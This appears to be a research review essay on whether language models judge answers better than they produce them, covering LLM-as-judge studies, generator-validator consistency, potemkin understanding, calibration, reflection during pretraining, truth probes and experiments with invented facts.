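In their results for Qwen3-32B on maths, whether the model judges hard problems better than it solves them depends on the correction for guessing. On hard problems, which the 15 models solved 20 to 30 per cent of the time on average, it solved about 60 per cent and had a balanced accuracy of about 70 per cent as a judge. On problems of medium difficulty, it solved about 80 per cent and had a balanced accuracy of about 75 per cent. The correction applied to GPT-5.4's basketball verdicts lowers these judging scores to about 40 and 50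 per cent, well below the solving rates at both levels. Without it, the model appears to be better at judging than solving on the hard problems and worse on the medium ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that language models judging an answer often work out their own solution and compare the two. They therefore accept most right answers to easy problems, but on harder ones they reject right answers because their own solution is wrong. In 39 per cent of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake.

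In extreme cases this method does worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks one of the two wrong ones. It then rejects every right answer. If the wrong answers it judges are split evenly between the two wrong options, it accepts the half that match its own answer and rejects the rest. Its balanced accuracy is then 25 per cent. Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason judges scored below 50 per cent on some of the hardest verbal reasoning problems.

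Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee that a model can judge answers to it well, either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy at judging answers differed by about 10 points, so at least one of them was noticeably worse at judging than at solving.

How well a judge catches errors depends even more on which model made them. When judging maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or slip up in arithmetic, while strong ones more often make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from related families, which may have lowered the second figure, but Zhou and colleagues found that nearly every judge caught a smaller share of errors from stronger models.

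Neither of these studies covers programming. Jiang and colleagues looked at one coding task, in which a model repeatedly revised a program to make it easier to read. The model preferred the revised version only 53 per cent of the time, and the revisions mostly just made variable names longer. Readability is a matter of taste, so this result doesn't show whether models can find bugs. Programmers can often look for bugs by running the code instead of relying on a model's judgment.

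### Marking proofs

A written proof is harder to mark this way because a judge can't just compare final answers. Models now write many such proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, now reports that GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49 per cent of the problems.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares how well four open models and two leading commercial ones mark competition proofs that people had already graded. The smaller open models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate, but up to about 25 per cent less consistent when they judged the same proof again. Every model's accuracy changed with the wording of the prompt, and with better prompts Qwen3.5-35B could match Gemini 3.1 Pro. A poor judging score may therefore reflect a poor prompt. This applies to the earlier studies too, although Jiang and colleagues tried several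 prompts and found little change.

Some models also mark far too generously. On the university-level proofs in *QEDBENCH* (2026), the human consensus mark was 67.7 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 90.2. DeepSeek-V3's was much closer at 72.2, but two markers can give the same total and still disagree about which proofs are right.

These figures for writing and marking proofs come from different models and problems, so they don't show which task models do better. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that marking was best with a strong model, several combined evaluations and a marking scheme for each problem. The marking scheme lists what a correct proof needs to contain, so the judge doesn't have to solve the whole problem alone.

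## Do a model's verdicts agree with what it writes?

A language model's verdicts usually agree with what it writes, but the rate of agreement varies widely with the task and the model. Some models write an answer and then judge it wrong when shown it in a new conversation.

How often a model agrees with its own answers is different from how accurately it judges them. A model that writes the right answer 80 per cent of the time and judges perfectly will reject the other 20 per cent, so it agrees with itself only 80 per cent of the time. A model that approves every answer always agrees with itself, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

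### Measuring agreement

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, the degree to which a model's verdicts agree with what it generates.

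Counting how often a model approves its own answers would give a perfect score to a model that approves everything, so Li and colleagues measured consistency in two other ways. For some tasks, they asked at random for a right or a wrong answer, and counted the model as consistent if it later gave the matching verdict. For others, the model had to choose between two texts in random order, such as an original sentence and the model's funnier rewrite. A model that ignored the texts would be consistent about half the time.

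In tests run in June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent on 95 per cent of trivia questions and 94 per cent of style changes, but on only 76 per cent of sums and 62 per cent of puzzles that involve changing one number in an equation to reach a new total. It averaged 76 per cent over five tasks, slightly below GPT-3.5's 79 per cent. The open model Alpaca-30B averaged 60 per cent over six tasks.

GPT-4 was least consistent, at 52 per cent, on a task in which it had to write as a given persona even when the topic conflicted with the persona's beliefs. In Li and colleagues' example, the persona is an advocate of gun control and the topic is the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model writes that the right to bear arms is critical. When asked who probably wrote this, it picks an advocate of the Second Amendment over an advocate of gun control. This verdict is sensible but counts as inconsistent because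 the model ignored the persona when writing.

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on cases where its answers and verdicts agreed, without telling it which answers were right. The rate of agreement rose from 60 to about 93 per cent, the quality of its answers improved by about 15 per cent, and its verdicts became about 6 per cent more accurate.

### Defining a concept and using it

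In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a related conflict between how a model defines a concept and how it uses it. Teachers can test a student with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong.

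Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of texts such that any person who marks all of them correctly must also mark every other relevant text correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it marks every text in a keystone correctly but marks at least one other text incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

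In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The researchers marked 94.2 per cent of the definitions as correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when asked to write an example and when asked to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They misclassified examples about 28 per cent of the time. The researchers report this figure as 0.55 because they doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

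*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* criticises the doubling for making the results look worse and harder to read. But it also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled, so it reports 20 per cent for each instead of 40.

A more serious objection in the post is that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues tested a stricter keystone, which also required several correct classifications, and found that it predicted further success only slightly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would do that only 35 per cent of the time.

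Some of the tasks were also hard. One was to construct a game with a three-by-three table of payoffs, no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (where no player could do better without another doing worse). Many people who can define the term might make mistakes on this task. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they support this only with selected examples.

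They also tested agreement directly. Each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then said in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. West and colleagues asked models similar questions about their own stories. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost as often. Models trained to reason before answering contradicted themselves much less. The rate was less than 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first.

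The reasoning models lost this advantage in another test. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, gave both a right answer and a slightly wrong one, and then graded them. The grades disagreed with the intended labels 31 per cent of the time on average, and 33 per cent for o3-mini. The LessWrong post includes a request for an explanation of this contrast. One possibility is that slightly wrong answers are hard both to write and to catch. Accepting every answer would produce 50 per cent disagreement, and three of the nine models came close, at 41 to 43 per cent.

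### Which side is wrong?

When a model's verdict disagrees with what it wrote, the writing or the verdict is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of both. In one, GPT-4o judges better than it writes. It explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then recognises that they don't.

In the other, Claude writes a question about a family reunion, where one guest tells another, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude answers that the two are third cousins, then rejects that answer when grading it. Claude was wrong to reject it, because the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins.

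Mancoridis and colleagues treat both cases as misunderstanding. They argue that the rate of disagreement is therefore a lower bound on how often models misunderstand, since a model can also write a wrong answer and then approve it, which counts as agreement. For their purpose, it doesn't matter whether the answer or the verdict was wrong. But the combined rate can't test the stronger conclusion that models judge worse than they produce, because that conclusion predicts cases like the cousins and not cases like the rhymes.

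When a model's verdict contradicts what it wrote, researchers can often tell which is wrong if they can check one of the two. *PotARCin* (2026) uses puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model first writes the rule as a computer program, and the researchers keep only programs that pass all the puzzle's examples. They then compare each program with the model's other responses, such as its verdict on whether a new pair of grids follows the rule. The combined results from all five models show that models frequently contradict rules they have correctly written down. In these cases the program is probably right and the verdict wrong, although a program can pass every example and still fail on a new grid.

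### Twelve tests of newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the largest study of whether models' verdicts agree with what they write. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and other professional work. For each question, the model named the concept the answer depended on, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction. It then wrote something using that concept and judged the result in a separate prompt. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 pairs, each consisting of a piece of writing and the model's verdict on it.

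Because some tests are easier to pass by luck, Mancoridis and Hitzig apply the same correction for guessing that turned GPT-5.4's 84 per cent on basketball scores into 68:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here chance is the agreement that guessing would produce, so a score of 0 is no better than guessing and a negative score is worse. These are the results for the ten yes-or-no tests, averaged over the models:

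| What the model had to write | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|
| An example with a list of attributes, at least one of them false | 0.91 |
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| An example with a list of true attributes | 0.78 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 0.77 |
| An invalid example of the concept | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | 0.66 |
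| A list of examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

Models vary widely around these averages. When the task was to give a right answer with wrong reasoning, GPT-4o later recognised every one of its bad explanations, while the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. Mistral Large called its own invalid examples invalid only 28 per cent of the time, a score of −0.44.

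The remaining two tests involve rewriting a multiple-choice question. In one, the model changes the question so that every option becomes wrong, adds "none of the above", and then answers the new version. It might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and leave the options 8, 9 and 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a corrected score of 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.31, GPT-5.1 had 0.20 and GPT-5.2 had 0.13. GPT-5.2's score means it chose "none of the above" about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options. The standard error is 0.16, so its score isn't clearly different from guessing.

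GPT-5.2 may have rewritten the questions badly or answered them badly. If a model changes the sum to 3 + 7, one of the original options, 10, is right, and a model that then picks it counts as inconsistent despite answering correctly. Mancoridis and Hitzig had GPT-5 Pro check 200 outputs from across the tests, but told it to check only whether they followed the format instructions and to ignore whether the content was correct.

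The low score for incomplete reasoning is just as ambiguous. In one case, GPT-5 had to diagnose a 13-year-old's knee pain and leave a gap in its explanation. It correctly named osteochondritis dissecans, a disorder of the bone beneath the cartilage, and described the pain, the sports injury and the tenderness, but left out the X-ray finding. It then denied that the explanation was incomplete. That verdict was wrong only if the explanation needed the X-ray finding. Otherwise, GPT-5 judged its explanation correctly but had failed to write an incomplete one.

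Chance variation explains little of the disagreement. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the pairs five times each, an average of 92 per cent of the runs for each pair gave that pair's most common result.

A bigger problem is that "yes" is the consistent reply in all ten yes-or-no tests. Even for the false attributes, the question is whether it is true that the example does not have them all. A model that always replied "yes" would score 1 on every test, a problem Li and colleagues had avoided by randomising. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. That tendency can't explain the disagreements, since each required a "no", but it could explain why some models seem more consistent than others.

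### Consistency and medical mistakes

Someone choosing a model to review its own work might prefer one that agrees with itself. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether such models are more reliable, using 215 errors that clinicians had confirmed in medical conversations. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety at length and advises emergency care only if the symptoms get worse. The clinicians judged that urgent safety advice should have come first.

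The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig fitted a statistical model to 440 combinations of nine models and 49 medical concepts, controlling for each model's score on a medical exam. They excluded Gemini 3 because its developer had withdrawn the version they were using. The coefficient for consistency, measured as corrected agreement, was 1.116, so a model that is 0.1 more consistent than another has about 12 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake. If the less consistent model repeats 40 per cent of the mistakes, the other would be expected to repeat about 43 per cent.

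The evidence is weaker than it would be from 440 independent observations, because the link exists only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was far from statistically significant (p = 0.66). The evidence is therefore a pattern across nine models, which could differ in many other ways. The main result is significant at p = 0.036 after accounting for how observations from the same model are related, but without the test on incomplete reasoning, its coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer significant.

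The strength of this test's link to medical mistakes is surprising. A model scores well by recognising a gap in its own reasoning, and many of the medical mistakes are omissions, so one would expect high scorers to make fewer of them. The result would be less surprising if the test partly measured readiness to say "yes", because a model that agrees too easily might also go along with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. Nobody has tested this explanation, but reversing half of the questions, so that "no" was the consistent reply, would show how much of the link comes from readiness to agree.

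A high rate of agreement doesn't show that a model is safe to leave unsupervised. A model that gives bad advice and then approves it is consistent, but its check doesn't catch the mistake.

### Would a rational speaker disagree with itself?

Even a speaker with coherent beliefs may often say one correct answer and almost never say another. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but few people would mention oganesson, a synthetic element. If a researcher measured the speaker's confidence in an answer by the probability of saying it, the speaker would seem to doubt that oganesson is a noble gas.

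Rodriguez and colleagues work out how the two probabilities ought to be related. They imagine a speaker who is unsure which answers are correct, and who therefore spreads belief over many possible lists of correct answers. To answer a question, the speaker draws one of these lists according to its probability and says something from it. When asked for a wrong answer, the speaker says something that isn't on the list. For an answer y:

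- p_V is the probability the speaker gives to y being correct.
- p_G is the probability of saying y when asked for a correct answer.
- p_G′ is the probability of saying y when asked for an incorrect answer.
- a is the average probability of saying y as a correct answer, over the lists that include it.
- b is the average probability of saying y as an incorrect answer, over the lists that leave it out.

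The speaker offers y as correct only if the list includes it, so p_G = p_V × a. The speaker offers it as incorrect only if the list leaves it out, so p_G′ = (1 − p_V) × b. Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives Rodriguez and colleagues' theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) × r, where r = b / a

The left-hand side is the odds that y is correct. Suppose r is 1, and the speaker says "helium" with probability 0.40 when asked for a noble gas and 0.004 when asked for something that isn't one. The odds are 0.40 / 0.004 = 100. If the probabilities for "oganesson" are 0.002 and 0.00002, the odds are also 100. The verdict on both answers should therefore be 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the speaker says "helium" 200 times as often. Dividing by p_G′ removes the effect of how common a word is.

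The assumption that r is 1 is doubtful here. It means that a speaker who wrongly believed helium was not a noble gas would name it about 40 per cent of the time when asked for a substance that isn't a noble gas, despite having thousands of others to choose from. If the true figure were 4 per cent, r would be 0.1 and p_G′ would be 0.0004. The ratio p_G / p_G′ would then be 1,000, ten times the true odds. This error matters less for ranking answers, since the order stays right if r is about the same for all of them. Rodriguez and colleagues say they can't estimate r even in simple cases.

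The same theory implies that a rational speaker will sometimes reject its own answers, even if its beliefs are coherent. For example, a speaker that samples its answers from its beliefs and is 80 per cent sure that Australia's capital is Canberra will sometimes say "Sydney", but it should say no when asked whether Sydney is right. A speaker that has no idea when someone was born, but has to name a date, should reject any date it names.

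But some disagreements are still inconsistent with the theory. Since a can't be greater than 1, p_G can't be greater than p_V. A rational speaker who almost always gives 15 as the answer to 7 + 8 must be almost certain that 15 is correct, and can't also call it false. Researchers can therefore find real contradictions without knowing r by looking for answers that a model is more likely to give than to endorse.

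Rodriguez and colleagues point out that language models don't have the single coherent set of beliefs that the theory assumes, but their correction still makes likelihood scores a better guide to correctness. They measured how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one to the same prompt. For Google's Gemma-2-9b-it on tests of following instructions, the correct response had the higher ordinary likelihood 57.5 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Dividing the likelihood by the probability of the same text without any prompt, an easier-to-compute substitute for p_G′, raised the figure to 81.0 per cent. The correlation between the likelihood scores and the model's verdicts rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

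So part of the apparent disagreement came from how common a response was, but much of it remained after the correction. The correction doesn't always increase agreement. On programming problems, the version that takes less compute made a larger Gemma model's scores more accurate but reduced their correlation with the model's verdicts from 0.34 to 0.22. Using p_G′ itself raised the correlation slightly, to 0.39.

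Rodriguez and colleagues also trained models to make their corrected likelihood scores agree more closely with their verdicts. The best correlation on programming rose to 0.76, and the verdicts became no less accurate. They didn't show that the models' single best answers improved, so the training may have mainly improved how the models rank less likely answers.

### Probabilities and reports about grammar

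Grammar is a useful test case because a model can show what it has learned either by answering whether a sentence is grammatical or by assigning a higher probability to grammatical sentences. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that asking models directly underestimates what they know. To answer correctly, a model also has to know what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions truthfully, so one that had never seen the word could fail despite having learned the rules of English.

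Probability has a different problem, which is that it depends on what a sentence says as well as on how it says it. Hu and colleagues write the probability of a sentence s as a sum over possible messages m and over g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

With some simplifying assumptions, the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the probability of its message. An ungrammatical version has roughly the same probability multiplied by a small factor for the error. The error can affect the probability much less than a change of message does.

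Suppose that an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely, and that people write "he went to the store" 10,000 times as often as "Cordelia went to the store". Then "He went to the store herself" is ten times as likely as "Cordelia went to the store herself", even though only the second is grammatical. Similarly, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

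The remedy is to compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences with nearly the same message, such as "The moons emerge" and "The moons emerges". Hu and colleagues tested this on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80 per cent of the English pairs. In both languages, the probabilities within a pair also tended to differ more when people saw a bigger difference in acceptability.

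When Hu and colleagues mixed all the English sentences together, probability did a poor job of separating the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. A randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after adjusting for length and word frequency. A probability threshold can test validity when the candidates are much alike, as possible birthdays are, but sentences differ too much in length and subject.

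Hu and colleagues link this result to the generative AI paradox, because the same models almost always write grammatical sentences. Their framework suggests that models rarely write ungrammatical sentences because the total probability of all such sentences is small. But a particular ungrammatical sentence about a common subject can still be more likely than each of millions of grammatical sentences about rare subjects.

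Some linguists think minimal pairs make the test too easy. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from people. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the system it is testing. This is a good reply if the question is whether the model has learned the rules of grammar, but a weaker one if someone wants to use the model as a proofreader, because a text to be corrected doesn't come with a correct version beside it.

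Hu and colleagues didn't ask their models for verdicts, so their results don't measure how far verdicts fall short of probabilities. But a gap wouldn't be surprising, because pretraining trains the probabilities directly and trains verdicts only where someone in the corpus discusses grammar. A wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell "The moons emerge" from "The moons emerges". The model may have learned the difference without learning to report it.

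## Does predicting text by itself teach a model to judge?

Predicting text teaches a language model to judge, at least to a useful extent. Base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, can tell right answers from wrong ones well above chance if the prompt shows them how to reply. Some also flag errors in reasoning they have just processed. However, the most carefully controlled experiment started with models that developers had already post-trained, so it can't show where the ability came from.

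### Asking a base model whether an answer is true

In the classic test, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters judge answers (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). The models are long out of date, but they are still relevant because the argument about next-token prediction is about base models.

A base model only continues documents, so the prompt is written like an unfinished test question. It contains a question, a proposed answer, the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the words "The proposed answer is:". Kadavath and colleagues treat the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as its verdict and call it P(True).

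The first experiment used answers that people had written for multiple-choice tests, and paired each correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model's P(True) closely matched how often the answers were right, except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident. Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated.

The models were worse at judging their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, school maths and programming questions. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50 per cent. With 20 examples of answers marked true or false, it was well calibrated. Answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were right far more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, so judging improved faster than answering, much as Song and colleagues later found on one of their measures.

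The 20 labeled examples seem to have shown the models how to express a verdict, while pretraining supplied the knowledge behind it. Kadavath and colleagues found that extra examples mainly improved calibration, and did less for how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. A model can be calibrated without being able to separate them. If half of its answers are right, it can give every answer a P(True) of 0.5 and be perfectly calibrated, but useless as a judge. Also, 20 examples can't contain the answers to thousands of other trivia questions.

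The models also became much less accurate when the researchers replaced the last option in exam questions with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples didn't help. Choosing "none of the above" requires a model to reject each of the other answers, rather than just compare them to find the best one.

Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same with newer models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between right and wrong, or that the model is overconfident about them.

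One remedy was to show the model several of its own answers before asking whether one of them was correct. A model asked five times for the third US president might answer Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. If the prompt lists all five answers and then asks about Monroe, the repetition of Jefferson suggests that Monroe is wrong. This helped considerably with short answers but less with maths solutions and programs, which rarely repeat word for word.

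Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't distinguish the truth from what people say, so a base model's verdicts may repeat popular mistakes.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives some evidence of this. GPT-4's base version did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but post-training improved its score greatly. So post-training made GPT-4 better at choosing a true answer over a popular one, even though it damaged the model's calibration, as the plots reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show.

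Post-training may distort a model's confidence more than its ranking of answers. On a range of multiple-choice exams, GPT-4's average score was about the same before and after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human preferences by raising its temperature to 2.5. With two options, that changes a probability of 0.95 to 0.76 but doesn't change which option is more likely.

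In these tests, the answer is a single letter. Most questions have answers that a model can phrase in many ways, and next-token prediction doesn't obviously make a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those that meant the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 70 per cent of the samples fall in the largest group, the model's confidence in that answer is taken to be 70 per cent.

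Across four sets of questions and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated in this sense when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they first reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument that a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, it could easily lower its loss by being less confident in those cases. Training should produce this adjustment, provided that the model can recognise those cases from the question alone. When the model reasons before answering, its answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written, so it can't make the adjustment in advance.

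Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this way exactly when no such improvement remains. They proved only weaker versions of the other steps, including the assumption that training finds the easy improvements. But models seem able to forecast their own success. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to estimate its chance of answering a question correctly. It estimated an 18 per cent chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and a 78 per cent chance when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

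The result shows that next-token prediction can leave a model with usable information about its own reliability, without any label for right or wrong. But a model that is calibrated over meanings still hasn't judged anything, because someone else has to draw the samples, group them by meaning and count them.

### Objecting to planted errors

A model can also show judgment by detecting and correcting an error in the middle of a text. In 2025, DeepSeek reported that this kind of "reflection" emerged in its R1 model during reinforcement learning, and many researchers came to attribute it to that stage.

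*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether the open OLMo-2 models could correct a flawed solution, using 40 snapshots saved at different points in pretraining. The problems came from six sets covering maths, code, logic and trivia. For most of these sets, a stronger model planted small errors in a correct solution so that it reached a wrong answer. The researchers then gave OLMo-2 the problem and the flawed solution, followed by "Wait,", and checked whether it went on to reach the right answer. One snapshot continued, "Wait, 120 is not a multiple of 100. Let's check our work."

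The model recovered at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations of snapshot and problem set. A single recovery is a very easy standard to meet, because one of the sets contains 9,070 flawed solutions. A more informative result is that the share of right answers rose with pretraining computation. Its correlation with the logarithm of that computation averaged 0.76 over the six sets.

A model that gets better at maths will recover more often even if it never notices the planted error, because it can ignore the flawed solution and start again. Essential AI counts every such recovery as "implicit reflection", so that category is weak evidence of judging. Recoveries in which the model acknowledged a mistake are better evidence. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, these increased steadily with pretraining (a correlation of 0.86), while recoveries without an acknowledgement showed no trend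 (0.01).

The word "Wait," hints that something is wrong. Without it, the models still recovered, and more often as pretraining went on, but less often than with it. They recovered most often when the prompt ended "Wait, I made a mistake". With "Wait," alone, a model recovered about as often as with that longer prompt if it went on to acknowledge an error, and otherwise about as often as with no hint.

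The experiment lacks a control in which "Wait," follows a correct solution. People who write "wait" are usually about to object, so a base model may learn to object after it whether or not anything is wrong. Requiring a correct final answer partly guards against this, since objecting alone doesn't solve the problem. The missing control matters more in a second test, where the models read their own wrong answers to questions that every snapshot of that size had failed. On GSM8K, longer pretraining correlated strongly with acknowledging an error (0.75) but only weakly with fixing it (0.26). This could mean that models learn to detect errors before they learn to correct them, as Essential AI suggests, or just that they became more likely to object to any answer.

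Even so, some of the objections are specific and lead to the right answer, and reinforcement learning can't have produced them. Essential AI was surprised to find so many in models trained on ordinary web data. That number is less surprising if the loss rewards predicting what people would say when they find a mistake.

### Truth inside the network

Researchers can also look for judgment without relying on what a model writes. As a model processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the sentence is true. Several groups have found that a single probe can separate true statements from false ones on subjects as different as arithmetic and geography.

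*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that next-token prediction teaches a model to separate true statements from false ones because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better, even if nothing on the page corrects either one.

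They tested this idea with a tiny network and sequences of two invented facts. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the network works out from the first fact which kind of sequence it is reading, its loss on the second falls by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

when the number of possible answers is very large. The saving is 0.69 nats if half of the sequences are correct and 0.056 if 99 per cent are. The network learned the distinction even at 99 per cent. It first memorised the facts, and only later came to separate true sequences from false ones.

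It also mattered whether the training data included false sequences. In a simplified version of the network with fixed attention, the separation appeared even when every training sequence was true. But when Ravfogel and colleagues let the network learn where to direct its attention, and trained it only on true sequences, it learned to ignore the first fact, which was never useful, and then couldn't handle false sequences. This small example agrees with the theory that correct examples alone may not be enough for a model to learn to recognise errors.

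The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of events labeled "certain-false" appeared in the same news article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label marks events that the article itself presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled strike, and an accurate article can contain several. "True" in their toy world also means only the most common answer in the training data, so a network that learned this way would treat a sufficiently popular myth as true.

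A probe can sometimes rank answers better than the model's own verdicts do. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about people's spouses, books' authors, and the companies behind products and records. If the correct answer wasn't among the samples, they added it. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and measured how often each scoring method scored the right one higher.

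One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There were two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, so there were eight ways to pair an acceptable answer with a wrong one. The likelihood score ordered three of these pairs correctly, P(True) five, and the probe all eight.

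P(True) beat likelihood for every model and every type of question, so these models judged answers better than they produced them. The probe beat P(True) by an average of 40 per cent, with a range from 14 per cent for Llama 3 to 57 per cent for Gemma 2. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

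These results count against the strong conclusion that models judge worse than they produce, but they don't show that prediction alone teaches judging, because developers had post-trained all three models. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on answers they had labelled right or wrong. They kept the test facts out of its training, so it couldn't have memorised the answers, but it learned from the labels which features of the hidden state to use. Without such labels, neither the model nor its user has access to the probe's ranking.

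### Learning invented facts

None of this work controlled how often a model had read about a particular fact. *The Future of Facts* did so by using invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The study had 25 invented facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias) and ten paraphrases of each fact, for 1,500 sentences in total.

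They trained eight models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training used ordinary next-token prediction and included no questions, verdicts or false statements about the invented facts. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They asked the second question in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that always replying "true" wouldn't help.

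All eight models could verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, their verdicts were well above chance while they could name almost none of the answers, so correcting for guessing would not remove the gap. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed for the smaller Phi-4. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when either ability appeared.

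The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to name the invented answers. The accuracy of their verdicts fell more slowly and then levelled off, ending higher for larger models and for those that had trained longer on the invented facts. It stayed level even while the models' loss on the original sentences kept rising.

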